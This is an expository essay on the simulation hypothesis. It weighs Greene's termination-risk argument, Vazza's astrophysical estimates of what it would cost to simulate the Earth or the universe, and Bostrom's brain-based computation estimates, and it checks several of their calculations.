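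The 50% figure assumes that we are equally likely to be on each simulated level, which isn't necessarily true. Suppose one unsimulated civilization runs a million simulations, and ten of those simulated civilizations each run a thousand more. There are three levels, but 99% of the simulated civilizations have unsimulated simulators. A weaker form of the critics' point still holds. Even unsimulated simulators can't be sure that they are unsimulated, particularly if they accept Bostrom's argument, so they too might be curious about the discovery.

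The critics also argue that discovering we live in a simulation would change little. Trees and clouds would still exist, as Greene accepts, and people would still have wars and climate change to deal with. Most people may already believe that an intelligent being made the world, and they go on with their lives. Some physicists would take up simulation science, but a student who wanted to be a social worker would have no obvious reason to do so.

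The critics' view is plausible if the discovery is only an odd pattern in data, but much less plausible if people could do something with it. The critics assume that the host would stay inaccessible, so the simulation would be just one more layer of nature. Yampolskiy wants to find a fault that we could exploit, and a world whose engineers had learned to use one would soon stop resembling any unsimulated history. Greene's argument is therefore stronger against hacking than against the measurements he discusses.

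The critics reply that even if the consequences were large, a mistake in an unsimulated world could have the same ones. A faulty instrument or a bad theory might lead a laboratory there to announce that its world is a simulation, and everyone might believe it. Simulators could learn what would happen next by watching a simulated world in which the announcement was true. This also weakens Greene's claim that an abnormal observation would demonstrate that we are simulated. A strange reading might equally be an error or a new law of nature, and physicists would probably argue about it for years, as they would in an unsimulated world. The reply works less well for something that no unsimulated world could contain, such as Bostrom's window with a link.

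Finally, someone might accept that all this makes the danger remote but think that we should avoid even a remote chance of catastrophe. The critics answer that the simulators might instead be waiting for the discovery, and might end worlds that seem unlikely to make it. Caution would then be a reason both to test and not to test, so it would give no guidance.

These two possibilities may not be equally likely. Simulators who wanted us to find out could simply tell us, so they would have little reason to punish us for failing to run a particular experiment. Simulators who wanted an undisturbed history would have a motive for ending one that was disturbed. But Greene's motive depends on research simulations being common, and Hanson thinks that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations will exist for storytelling and entertainment, whose audiences might enjoy watching people discover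 the truth. A researcher may need many runs to answer one question, though a popular entertainment might also have many customers, and nobody has good evidence about the proportions.

### What our survival so far tells us

People have discussed the simulation hypothesis in public for a quarter of a century, and nobody has shut us down. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2019) count this as evidence, though perhaps only weak evidence, that simulators tolerate the discussion. As with Yampolskiy's list of harmless attempts, nobody would be left to report a case in which the simulators did end a world.

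Whether this should make us discount our own survival as evidence is disputed. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the historical record systematically understates how often catastrophes destroy observers. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this creates a bias like survivorship bias. For example, you might start out 50% confident that simulators always tolerate the debate, with the alternative being that they end half of the worlds that have it. If you treat survival as ordinary evidence, you should now be 67% confident that they are tolerant. If you think survival is no evidence, because you could not have observed anything else, you should stay at 50%. Greene takes the ordinary view in his roulette example, counting the click as weak evidence that the gun is unloaded even though a player who was shot would not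 be there to consider it.

On either view, our survival is almost no evidence about the danger that Greene describes. We have survived mostly talk, which he and Bostrom already consider safe, and a few tests that found no sign of a simulation. We have no experience of a positive result. Turchin and colleagues also think that philosophizing would probably not end a simulation, since it is likely to be inevitable, whereas undeniable glitches could, unless the simulators rewound the simulation and corrected them. They still rank the danger from glitches well below that of overloading the host, because simulators can remove glitches over many runs.

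### Would the same reasoning forbid ordinary physics?

Greene discusses the objection that his warnings would condemn all technological progress, because more people and machines require more computation from the host. He replies that ordinary technology adds a limited and predictable amount, unlike simulations that can contain further simulations without end. This reply addresses only computation, and his case against testing has the separate difficulty that physicists might discover a simulation by accident.

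Greene's argument depends on what an experiment reveals, whatever the experimenters intend. One proposal he discusses would look for a pattern in high-energy cosmic rays, which astronomers could notice while studying the rays for other reasons. *The Search for Technosignatures* suggests that a host's methods of saving resources might show up as quantum phenomena. If so, every quantum physics laboratory is gathering relevant evidence and taking some of the risk Greene describes.

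Ordinary physics has other benefits, so an experiment that finds no trace of a simulation can still be worth doing. But under Greene's rule about scientific conduct, benefits count only if the chance of destruction is exceedingly small. Whether ordinary physics passes therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to calculate. For colliders, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* lists the ways a disaster might happen: a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, a black hole that consumes the Earth, and a particle that converts ordinary matter into a strange form. Its method for putting an upper limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes accounts for the fact that observers always find that their own species has survived. No comparable method exists for shutdown, which would depend on what the simulators wanted from us.

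Insisting on proof of safety would halt a large part of physics and still not make us safe. Simulators who run ancestor-simulations have computers far beyond ours, so their ancestors presumably did not give up precise measurement. Hanson advises people who want their simulation to continue to make their world look like the simulators' recorded past, which led to rich and powerful descendants. A civilization that abandoned physics out of fear would look less like that past than one that carried on. Greene asks for much less than proof, only that scientists who propose a deliberate test consider the risk of termination when they justify it.

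## The view that a world like ours costs too much to simulate

Greene and Bostrom differ over what simulators might do to us, but both suppose that somebody could run a world like ours. Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, argues in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025) that nobody could, unless they lived in a universe with very different physics. The argument starts from the fact that a computer needs matter to hold its data and energy to change them, so the laws of physics limit what it can do, however well it is designed.

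### A limit on information and a price for erasing it

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on how much information an object can hold. It rests on entropy, which measures how many ways an object's smallest parts could be arranged without any visible difference. A black hole has entropy too, in proportion to its surface area. If an object held too much entropy for its size and energy, dropping it into a black hole would lower the total entropy of the world, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. Expressed in bits, the limit is

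I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here E is the object's total energy (its mass times the speed of light squared), R is the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses it, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. Dividing by ln 2, about 0.69, converts the answer into bits.

For the Earth, E is about 5.4 × 10^48 ergs (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule) and R is 6.37 × 10^8 centimetres. The constant ħc is 3.16 × 10^-17 erg-centimetres. The formula gives just under 10^75 bits.

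Vazza also uses the least energy a computer needs to erase one bit, kT ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. Erasing a bit reduces its two possible states, 0 and 1, to one. This lowers the memory's entropy, so the computer must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much. Vazza sets T at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the faint radiation that fills space, and calls this very optimistic. Erasing one bit then takes 2.6 × 10^-16 ergs, and erasing all the Earth's bits once takes about 2.5 × 10^59 ergs. Vazza takes this to be the energy needed to load the simulation into memory, and assumes that each step of the run needs roughly the same amount again.

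### The universe, the Earth and a coarser Earth

Vazza applies the two formulas to three simulations. Two of them go down to the Planck length, the tiny scale at which physicists would need a theory combining gravity with quantum mechanics, which they do not yet have. The third uses the finest scale that, on Vazza's reasoning, observations have probed throughout the Earth's interior.

| What the host simulates | Smallest length | Bits | Energy to erase each bit once |
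|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10^-33 cm | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^108 ergs |
| The Earth, at the Planck length | 1.6 × 10^-33 cm | 9.8 × 10^74 | about 3 × 10^59 ergs |
| The Earth, at the neutrino scale | 1.2 × 10^-21 cm | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^35 ergs |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10^78 ergs, counting all its mass as energy. Erasing the bits of a full copy would take 3 × 10^30 times as much, so a host in a universe like ours could not even load the data. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* supports this conclusion without relying on the energy needed for erasure. A computer made of all the matter in the universe could store no more information than the limit for the universe itself, so a complete copy would leave no room for anything else.

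Starting a simulation of the Earth at Planck-scale resolution would take about as much energy as a globular cluster, a ball of several hundred thousand stars, would release if all its mass were converted to energy. After a million time steps, the total would match the mass-energy of the entire Milky Way. If each step lasted one Planck time, the time light takes to cross one Planck length, those million steps would cover about 5 × 10^-38 seconds of the Earth's history.

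Nobody has measured anything at the Planck length, so Vazza allows simulators to use a coarser grid as long as it agrees with what people have observed. Particles with more energy have shorter wavelengths and so probe smaller distances. The Large Hadron Collider reaches about 10^-16 centimetres, but only in a ring 27 kilometres long. The most energetic cosmic rays reach 10^-24 centimetres, but they test only the last hundred kilometres or so of air, and simulators could treat the rest of the planet more roughly. Earthquake waves show no detail in the deep interior smaller than about a hundred kilometres.

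Vazza closes this gap with neutrinos, particles that interact so weakly that they can pass through the Earth. Detectors have recorded one with an energy of roughly 10^17 electronvolts, which corresponds to a length of 1.2 × 10^-21 centimetres. Vazza multiplies the number of bits for the Earth by the square of the ratio of the Planck length to this length. Loading the resulting number of bits would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, and Vazza accepts that an advanced civilization might have that much.

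### Millions of years for one second

The data for the coarser Earth could therefore be stored, and Vazza next considers speed. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and the limit rises with the system's energy. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* uses this to show that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. For one kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10^50.

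Vazza assumes the simulators use the densest possible computer, a black hole, and chooses the smallest one that can store the 1.65 × 10^51 bits. It would have about a hundred-thousandth of the Moon's mass and a radius of about a nanometre. In theory, a programmer could encode data in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation it gives off as it evaporates. Lloyd expects such a machine to be extremely difficult or impossible to build, so the assumption is generous to the simulators.

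The simulation must advance in steps short enough to follow the neutrino. Vazza sets each step at 4.1 × 10^-32 seconds, the time light needs to cross the smallest length, so one simulated second takes more than 10^31 steps. The black hole can perform 5.6 × 10^17 operations per second on each bit if it is swallowing hot matter, and 8 × 10^15 if it is not. At one operation per bit per step, a simulated second takes 4.2 × 10^13 seconds of computing (about 1.3 million years) in the first case and 3 × 10^15 seconds (about 100 million years) in the second. At the faster rate, simulating a century would take about 300,000 times the present age of the universe.

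Vazza calculates that the host would have to use between 10^73 and 10^75 ergs every second to run the simulation in real time. At those rates, it would use up the energy of the whole visible universe in 48 minutes to three days.

Vazza points out that splitting the work among many processors does not get round this, because it also splits the available energy. Each of a thousand processors gets a thousandth of the energy and runs a thousand times more slowly, so total operations per second stay the same, as Lloyd showed. Vazza grants that quantum computers can solve some problems in far fewer steps, but replies that the limits apply to machines of any design, and that no quantum computer could outperform a black hole working at the limit.

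The quantum answer is right about speed but doesn't establish how many operations the task requires. That matters less here because Vazza assumes only a few operations per bit per step. Nobody knows how an ordinary computer could simulate a large quantum system with so few operations, so the estimate already gives the host most of the benefit of a quantum computer.

Vazza also considers whether the host could follow neutrinos accurately with longer time steps, and tries 10^-20 seconds, about the shortest interval measured in a laboratory. At the rates above, a simulated second would then take between three minutes and three and a half hours. Vazza still thinks that nobody could steadily feed enough power through such a small black hole. But the longer step cuts the time by a factor of more than 10^11, so the millions of years come almost entirely from the short steps used to follow neutrinos.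 Chemists who simulate moving molecules typically use steps of about 10^-15 seconds. At that length, and still with one operation per bit, even the cooler black hole would run about eight times faster than real time. Real chemistry programs need many more operations than that, and they leave out most of nuclear physics.

### Slips in the arithmetic

Vazza converts 4.2 × 10^13 seconds to 1.4 × 10^7 years in both the preprint and the journal version, which is about ten times too long. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, which gives the 1.3 million years above. Vazza also makes the computer for the Planck-scale Earth slightly smaller than Jupiter, but the stated energy implies a radius ten times larger, closer to the Sun's. Another formula, which compares the energy needed to erase an object's bits with the energy the object contains, uses the object's energy where its radius should be. Vazza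 concludes from it that erasing the bits takes more energy than the object contains for anything heavier than about 25 protons. With the radius restored, the result doesn't depend on mass. For a computer at one degree above absolute zero, erasing the bits takes more energy than the object contains if the object's radius exceeds about 0.4 millimetres.

None of these changes the conclusion, and neither does a slip in the temperature of the matter falling into the black hole. Vazza gives it as about 10^7 degrees, but the printed formula gives about 7 × 10^12. With that higher temperature in the next equation, a simulated second would take about two years. Lloyd's limit rules this out, because the maximum speed depends on the energy of the whole black hole, not the heat of the gas around it. Applied to the black hole's mass, the limit gives 2.7 million years per simulated second.

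Lloyd's limit may be too high. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a lower one, under which a one-kilogram black hole could perform about 10^47 operations per second, thousands of times fewer than Lloyd allows. The gap widens for heavier black holes, and Vazza's could perform more than 10^14 times fewer operations per second under the lower limit than under Lloyd's.

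### The most a planet could hold

Bekenstein's formula gives the most information that anything with the Earth's energy and size could hold. Vazza treats this maximum as the amount that a simulation of the Earth must hold, but the amount needed can be far smaller.

Lloyd considers a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. For a sphere of that size and mass, Bekenstein's formula gives a maximum of about 10^42 bits. Lloyd estimates the real maximum at 2 × 10^31 bits by counting the possible states of hot radiation in the same space. Even that would require turning all the matter into energy, and the memory would look like "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10^25 atomic nuclei, so at one bit each it could store 10^25 bits, which is 10^17 times less than the formula allows. For the Earth, which has about 10^50 atoms,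 the formula allows some 10^25 bits per atom, although almost all of the planet is ordinary rock and metal.

Vazza recognizes part of the problem, having found in earlier work that a few times 10^16 bits could describe statistically how the web of galaxies evolves across the visible universe, far fewer than 10^124. Vazza replies that a full simulation without errors must include everything that happens on every scale, and thinks it implausible that the information could fall by several orders of magnitude. This reply would be fair if simulators wanted a perfect copy, but Vazza has already allowed them a coarser grid that agrees with our observations, and that change alone removed 24 orders of magnitude.

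Vazza's calculation of that reduction is also doubtful. Bekenstein's formula depends on an object's energy and radius and contains no smallest length, so a coarser grid does not change it. Scaling by the ratio of squared lengths fits a different limit, which allows a region a fixed number of bits per unit of surface area. Scott Aaronson gives this limit as about 10^69 quantum bits per square metre in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*. The two limits agree for a black hole, but for the Earth the surface limit is nearly a billion times higher. Scaling the surface limit down in the same way would give about 10^60 bits instead of 10^51. Vazza concedes that the scaling step is "less straightforward", and the physics gives no reason to prefer the number it produces.

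The 10^51 bits happen to amount to about a dozen per atom, which may be a reasonable estimate for a host that tracks every atom of a planet. The number has no clear connection to what it would take to track a neutrino.

### Computing without erasing

The minimum energy of kT ln 2 applies only when a computer destroys information. An operation that can be run backwards, such as changing 0 to 1 and 1 to 0, has no such minimum. Vazza acknowledges in a footnote that reversible computing is possible, but says that erasing is unavoidable for some operations and for correcting errors. One such operation is AND, which takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. Three different inputs give 0, so the input can't be recovered from an output of 0.

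According to Lloyd, whose work Vazza relies on for the speed limits, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. To compute an AND, for example, the computer can keep both inputs and write the answer into a third bit, so it loses no information. Programs built this way usually need more memory or time, because they must store their intermediate results until they can undo them. They do not need the energy that Vazza assigns to each operation.

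Error correction is a better reason to expect a simulation to use some energy. The host has to erase the record of each error it corrects, which takes kT ln 2 of energy, so the total depends on the error rate. A host that makes one error in a billion operations would need a billionth of the energy Vazza calculates. Lloyd thinks any real computer will waste energy, and that one running near the limit of speed could overheat from its errors alone. But Vazza's energy figures assume that the host erases as many bits as it processes, which no law of physics requires. The enormous power needed to run the simulation in real time depends on this assumption, although the estimate of millions of years per simulated second does not.

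Even with reversible computing, there would not be enough room to simulate the whole universe. For a simulation of the Earth, though, reversible computing removes the reason for thinking that each step must use up the energy of a cluster of stars.

### Does the whole interior need computing?

Vazza rejects cosmic rays as a test of the whole planet because they cross only a thin layer of air. The neutrino that sets the scale of the coarser Earth also crossed only a small part of the planet, which is about 12,700 kilometres across. *Observation of an ultra-high-energy cosmic neutrino with KM3NeT* (KM3NeT Collaboration, 2025) reports that it came from 0.6 degrees above the horizon and travelled about 140 kilometres to the detector on the floor of the Mediterranean. *Does the 220 PeV Event at KM3NeT Point to New Physics?* (Brdar and Chattopadhyay, 2025) puts the distance at 147 kilometres, about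 100 of them through rock and the rest through water. The collaboration adds that neutrinos with so much energy rarely come up through the planet, because they would collide with something on the way.

Neutrinos with less energy can make the longer trip. Suppose the scale were set by a neutrino of 10^14 electronvolts, an energy well within the range that the IceCube detector at the South Pole has observed. The smallest length would then be a thousand times larger, and Vazza's method would give a million times fewer bits. The smaller black hole needed to store them would be hotter and would take about a century to simulate one second. That is still far too slow for anyone who wants to watch history unfold, so a better choice of neutrino does not defeat Vazza's argument. But the choice of particle alone can change the result by a factor of a million.

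A more basic difficulty is that a simulation can contain a neutrino without a grid as fine as the neutrino's wavelength. To interpret their data, the KM3NeT team simulated neutrinos with up to 10^20 electronvolts, hundreds of times more than the one they detected. Their programs record each particle's position and energy and draw its collision point at random, without dividing the Earth into cells. A host could use the same method and would need to work out the details only for the few neutrinos that leave a trace in a detector, such as the 28,086 pulses of light recorded from the one KM3NeT detected.

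A defender of Vazza could correctly say that the KM3NeT programs work only because physicists had already worked out the probabilities of collisions, and that a host running the basic laws everywhere would have no such shortcut. But this limits the result to hosts that compute everything from those laws. Bostrom called simulating the whole universe at the quantum level "obviously infeasible" in 2003, and assumed that simulators would skip the inside of the Earth. Edge and Brown (2026), in a published commentary on Vazza's paper, make the related objection that only people's experience needs simulating. Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon, "I stand by my take", and said that the paper had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

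The estimate of millions of years also depends on the choice of host. Vazza uses the smallest black hole that can store the bits, but Lloyd's limit on computing speed rises in proportion to mass. Simulating the coarser Earth in real time takes about 4 × 10^82 operations per second, and at 5.4 × 10^50 per kilogram a host would need the mass of 37 Suns. Astronomers have detected black holes of about that mass. However, bits that represent neighbouring places must exchange signals at every step, and light travels only 10^-21 centimetres in one step. A host that large could not pass signals quickly enough, so this simulation probably could not run in real time. A heavier host could still run faster than Vazza's, and nobody inside would notice that it was slow, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down with everything else.

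### What the cost would do to the argument

If every simulation of people like us needed as much energy as Vazza's least demanding case, civilizations in a universe like ours would run none, and N_I in Bostrom's formula would be zero. Civilizations could then commonly reach maturity and want to simulate their ancestors, but nobody would be simulated, so all three claims of Bostrom's trilemma would be false. This would be a stronger result than showing that we are not simulated, because it would remove the reason for thinking that one of the three must be true.

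Both sides can accept Lloyd's limits on computers, so whether a world like ours is too demanding to simulate depends on how much computation it needs. *Simulation Inferences* takes the limits as evidence that simulating worlds is possible, because it uses Bostrom's estimate of 10^33 to 10^36 operations for a simulated world, and Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could do at least 10^14 times that many in one second. Vazza's coarser simulation of Earth needs 4 × 10^82 operations for one second of its history. Vazza considers this too much only for a host with our physics, and accepts that the objection does not apply to simulating one person's mind. The estimates differ because the two sides disagree about what the host has to compute, which the physics of computers cannot settle.

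The host that Vazza describes would also be hard for us to burden. It would process every bit of the planet at every step, whether that bit belonged to a rock or a running computer, so switching on another data centre would add nothing to its work. We could add to its load only if it normally saved computation by leaving things out.

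## The view that only experience needs simulating

Bostrom's host leaves out nearly everything that Vazza's host computes. It simulates people's brains, because an ancestor-simulation is meant to reproduce their mental lives, and only enough of their surroundings to keep them from noticing anything odd. Bostrom thinks the brains would take most of the computation, so he estimates the total for human history by multiplying the computation needed to run one brain for one second by the number of seconds that all people have lived.

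### From one brain to all of history

Bostrom uses two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. The lower one comes from Moravec, who started with the part of the retina that sharpens contrast, because engineers could already reproduce its function in a machine. Scaling up to the whole brain gives about 10^14 operations per second. The higher estimate is based on the number of synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 of them, and if each passes about a hundred signals a second, the total is 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second. Simulating sensory input adds almost nothing, because the senses take in at most about 10^8 bits per second.

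Bostrom then assumes that 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years each, and that a year has about 30 million seconds:

100 billion × 50 × 30 million = 1.5 × 10^20 seconds of human life

Simulating all of those lives takes 1.5 × 10^34 operations at 10^14 operations per second per brain, or 1.5 × 10^37 at 10^17. Bostrom's paper gives 10^33 to 10^36, which is about 15 times too low.

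Bostrom compares this with a computer the mass of a large planet, which he says could perform 10^42 operations per second. That rough figure comes from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury and assumes only mechanisms that engineers already understand. Bostrom writes that such a machine could simulate the whole mental history of humankind with less than a millionth of the work it can do in one second. With the product corrected, it could need up to 15 millionths.

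Correcting the slip lowers N_I, the number of simulations an interested civilization runs, by the same factor of 15. A civilization that set aside a millionth of one planet-sized computer for one year could run about two million histories at the higher brain figure, compared with 30 million at Bostrom's printed figure. Two million is still enough for the trilemma. If simulated people are not the majority, then either at most one civilization in about 1,400 matures or at most one mature civilization in 1,400 wants to simulate its past.

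The amount of computation a brain needs is much less certain than the multiplication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates that Bostrom and Anders Sandberg published in 2008 for simulating a brain at different levels of detail. They estimated 10^18 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second for a network of simplified neurons that send each other pulses, 10^22 for following the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail, and 10^25 for also following the chemistry of their metabolism. At the highest figure, one human history would take the planet-sized computer 25 minutes, and a millionth of the computer would finish one history every 48 years or so. Simulators would then have to commit far more than a tiny fraction of their resources to make simulated people the majority.

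Bostrom expects the figure to be at the low end. Neurons are noisy and unreliable, so he thinks the brain repeats much of its work, and a more dependable machine could skip the repetition. A study for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts, concluded that 10^15 floating-point operations per second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain does. But Bostrom's argument works only if simulated people have experiences, and a program that performed tasks as well as a person with fewer operations might feel nothing. If experience depends on the electrical oscillations Godfrey-Smith has in mind, and a simulation can reproduce them, as Chalmers thinks, the host would need something closer to the 10^22 figure.

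### Detail on demand

Most of the saving comes from simplifying the world outside people's heads. Bostrom would leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior. The host could reduce stars and galaxies to the few properties that people can observe from the Earth or from spacecraft in the solar system. Everyday objects in inhabited places might have to exist continuously, but the host could fill in their microscopic details when somebody looked. Bostrom makes an exception for computers, because their hidden workings produce results that people can check. The host might have to simulate them down to their individual logic elements.

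Video games already work this way in part. A game draws only what the player can see, and Bostrom points out that some games also generate their landscape as the player arrives, so the world has no fixed limit on its size. Such a game typically stores one starting number and a formula. When a player walks towards a new valley, the program uses the formula to calculate the hills, rivers and trees from the starting number and the valley's coordinates. The same coordinates always give the same valley, so the program can delete the valley when the player leaves and recreate it later. The only parts of the landscape it has to store are players' changes, such as a felled tree.

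A simulated world would need much better formulas, because some of its inhabitants, such as geologists, would study it closely. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligent AI would write the formulas. He supposes it could also work while the simulation runs, producing plausible sights and sounds from a fairly crude model of each person's surroundings. His estimate of the computation required doesn't include this work. It also leaves out animals, which would have to behave convincingly even if the host gave them no inner life.

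Vazza accepts that a simulation could generate detail on demand for everything beyond the Earth. In a footnote, Vazza grants that the simulators could make up the experiences of the few astronauts who have left the planet and feed invented data to astronomers, which Vazza says would take modest extra computation. Vazza does not explain there why simulators who can fake a galaxy well enough to satisfy astronomers could not also fake the Earth's core, which people know only through instruments at or near the surface.

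### The two estimates in one unit

Vazza's coarser Earth takes about 4 × 10^82 operations for each simulated second, at one operation per bit per step. Eight billion people, roughly the present population, need the following for the same second:

| What the host computes | Operations per simulated second |
|---|---|
| Eight billion brains, Bostrom's lower figure | 8 × 10^23 |
| Eight billion brains, Bostrom's higher figure | 8 × 10^26 |
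| Eight billion brains, including metabolism | 8 × 10^34 |
| The Earth, at the neutrino scale | 4 × 10^82 |

Bostrom's and Vazza's figures differ by 56 to 59 powers of ten. Their units do not match exactly, since one operation in a brain model may take hundreds or thousands of single-bit changes, but adjusting for that removes only two or three powers of ten. Even for the brains on the list that need the most computation, the gap is nearly 48 powers of ten.

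Almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from how much each host has to track and how often it has to update it. At Bostrom's higher figure, the host tracks about 8 × 10^24 synapses and updates each a hundred times a second. Vazza's host tracks 2 × 10^26 times as many items and updates each of them 2 × 10^29 times as often. Simulating people and their brains doesn't require such fine steps. Vazza notes that the smallest length in the simulation, about 10^-21 centimetres, seems safely smaller than anything known to matter in biology. A synapse is more than 10^16 times larger. The host needs the fine grid only if it has to simulate high-energy neutrinos passing through rock in the way Vazza supposes.

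### Who missed the point

Bostrom wrote in 2025 that critiques like Vazza's "miss the point" because they assume that a simulation would have to be fully comprehensive. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown made the same complaint in a 2026 commentary in *Frontiers in Physics*, which had published Vazza's paper, and, for a general audience, in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*. They think Vazza's calculations are probably correct, but that they rule out only a computer like ours working through the physics of a whole universe. In their view, the host only has to produce convincing experience for a finite number of people, much as a driving game can show a car hitting a wall without simulating the molecules of either.

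The physicist Michio Kaku dismissed the simulation hypothesis in a 2023 video, partly because modelling a goldfish bowl would involve something like 10^25 atoms. Updating that many atoms once would take more operations than simulating every human brain for ten seconds, by Bostrom's lower estimate. But the fish's owner sees some water, a few reflections and a fish, and a host that supplied those would not need to model the atoms.

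The complaint is fair to two of Vazza's three cases, the whole universe and the Earth at the Planck length. It is less fair to the third, a coarser simulation of the Earth. Edge and Brown describe Vazza as moving from the need for shared experience to Planck-scale computation everywhere at once, but the grid in this case is nearly a trillion times coarser than the Planck length. Vazza chose it because simulators need only match what people have observed. The disagreement over this case is about whether the host can match those observations without computing the places between them.

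Edge and Brown also suggest that experience may take little computation to simulate. They cite Markus Meister and Jieyu Zheng, who estimate that people take in and act on only about 10 bits of information per second, out of the vast amount that reaches their senses. This is weak support, because the estimate measures how much information a person gets through when typing, playing a game or memorizing numbers, not how much processing the brain does in the meantime. Bostrom's figure of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second is an estimate of that processing. If a host has to copy the brain's processing to produce experience, the low rate of 10 bits per second does not reduce the computation required.

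Vazza replied on Mastodon on 22 April 2026, joking about having been wrong all along but standing by the result. Vazza predicted that each side could keep telling the other, in paper after paper, that it had missed the point, and in a follow-up message called the dispute a clash of scholarly cultures. Vazza had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and named two that it cannot: a simulation of a single mind, and one run in an entirely different universe.

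That is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it leaves out the case Bostrom described, in which the simulators might live in a universe just like ours and simulate billions of people who share a world. Vazza considers this possibility in a few lines of the paper's conclusion.

### Does a shared world need a whole planet?

Vazza concedes that physics sets no obvious limit on simulating one person's brain and making everything else a detailed hallucination. With several people, Vazza argues, the host needs a consistent model of the world they share, and once those people do physical experiments, this "quickly escalates" into a model of the whole Earth at very small scales.

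Edge and Brown reply that Vazza asserts this escalation without arguing for it, and the paper indeed contains no calculation of it. They offer no calculation either for their own view, that the world has to be consistent only where somebody is investigating it. Like Bostrom, they compare the simulated world to a dream, and dreams show that a brain can produce convincing scenes with few resources. But dreamers do not check their observations against one another's, and a dream does not have to be consistent with the previous night's.

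Suppose two people are walking along a beach, and one examines a grain of sand through a magnifying glass. The host generates a shape and colour for the grain and stores them. If the other person then borrows the glass, the host uses that record to show the same grain from a slightly different angle, so that their experiences agree. It uses memory for that one grain and none for the rest of the beach. The records grow with the amount that people notice, regardless of the planet's size.

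By Bostrom's numbers, if every person who ever lived took in 10^8 bits per second for a whole lifetime, the records of all their sensations would total 1.5 × 10^28 bits. At one bit per atomic nucleus, about a tonne and a half of ordinary matter could store them. Vazza's coarser Earth needs 10^23 times as many bits. The harder part is computation rather than memory, because the simulator must work out new observations that fit the old ones according to rules the inhabitants have learned.

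Earthquakes are a good test because they let people at the surface compare evidence about the planet's interior. Thousands of instruments record the same waves, and their arrival times have to agree. The finest detail that earthquake waves show in the deep interior is a hundred kilometres across, and dividing the whole Earth into blocks of that size gives only about a million. Simulating the waves themselves would take smaller blocks. If each block were a hundred metres across and the host updated it a thousand times a second, with a thousand operations per update, the total would be about 10^21 operations per simulated second. That is roughly a thousandth of what simulating the world's brains takes at Bostrom's lower figure. For seismology, at least, the computation needed for a consistent interior is far below Vazza's requirement.

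Simulating the land surface could take more computation than simulating the brains. Suppose the host doesn't use detail on demand for the land, and instead tracks every cubic millimetre up to a height of ten metres, again with a thousand updates a second and a thousand operations per update. This would take about 1.5 × 10^30 operations per simulated second, nearly 2,000 times Bostrom's higher figure for the brains. His view that the brains would need most of the computation therefore depends on the host using a method such as detail on demand for the surroundings. But the planet-sized computer could still run this crude version of the land for 50,000 years of history in two and a half seconds, and the computation required remains 52 powers of ten below Vazza's estimate.

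A shared world also takes less computation per mind, because billions of minds can use the same surroundings, while a host that gives each mind a private world has to produce separate surroundings, including other people, for each one. Bostrom calls the people in a private world "shadow-people" if the host simulates them just well enough to fool the one real mind. He doubts that we can say how much less computation they would need than real people, or even whether something could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. He also calculates that there would have to be about 100 billion times as many single-mind simulations as ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in them. Even if shadow-people took no computation, a single-mind simulation would still have to run one brain for one lifetime, which is as much as an ancestor-simulation does for each inhabitant. Simulators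 therefore wouldn't save computation by choosing single-mind simulations.

Bostrom's argument would survive a very large error in these estimates. If a civilization gave one planet-sized computer to the project for a million years and wanted a million histories out of it, each history could use about 3 × 10^49 operations. That is some two trillion times what the brains need at Bostrom's higher figure, and nearly all of it would be left for the surroundings, the animals and the supervising software. Simulating a single second of Vazza's coarser Earth would take 10^33 times as many operations as are available for each history. To defeat the argument on computational grounds, a critic would have to show that keeping the surroundings convincing takes trillions of times more computation than running the brains. The extra computation would most likely come from the experiments and computers with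 which people make hidden detail matter.

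## Must the host's physics resemble ours?

Bostrom and Vazza disagree about how much a host has to compute, but both estimate what a computer can do from the physics we observe. If we are simulated, that physics belongs to the simulated world. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that the physics of the universe containing the host "may or may not resemble" ours. In the FAQ he says it is unclear how we could estimate the chance that the two are alike, except perhaps by speculating about why anyone makes simulations.

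Vazza's limits apply only to a host that obeys our physics, and a host in a different kind of universe might be vastly more powerful. But Bostrom's estimate of N_I, the number of ancestor-simulations a civilization runs, also assumes a planet-sized computer built under our physics.

### Trusting the physics but not the hands

One objection is that the simulation argument undermines itself. It starts from observations about what computers could do and gives us a reason to think we may be simulated, but if we are, those observations may not be evidence about the computers running the simulation. Fabien Besnard made a version of this objection in a 2004 manuscript, *Refutations of the Simulation Argument*, which Bostrom credits in the FAQ. *Online Appendices for Reality+* (Chalmers 2022) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark making the same point: "the computational resources of your own (simulated)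 universe are irrelevant".

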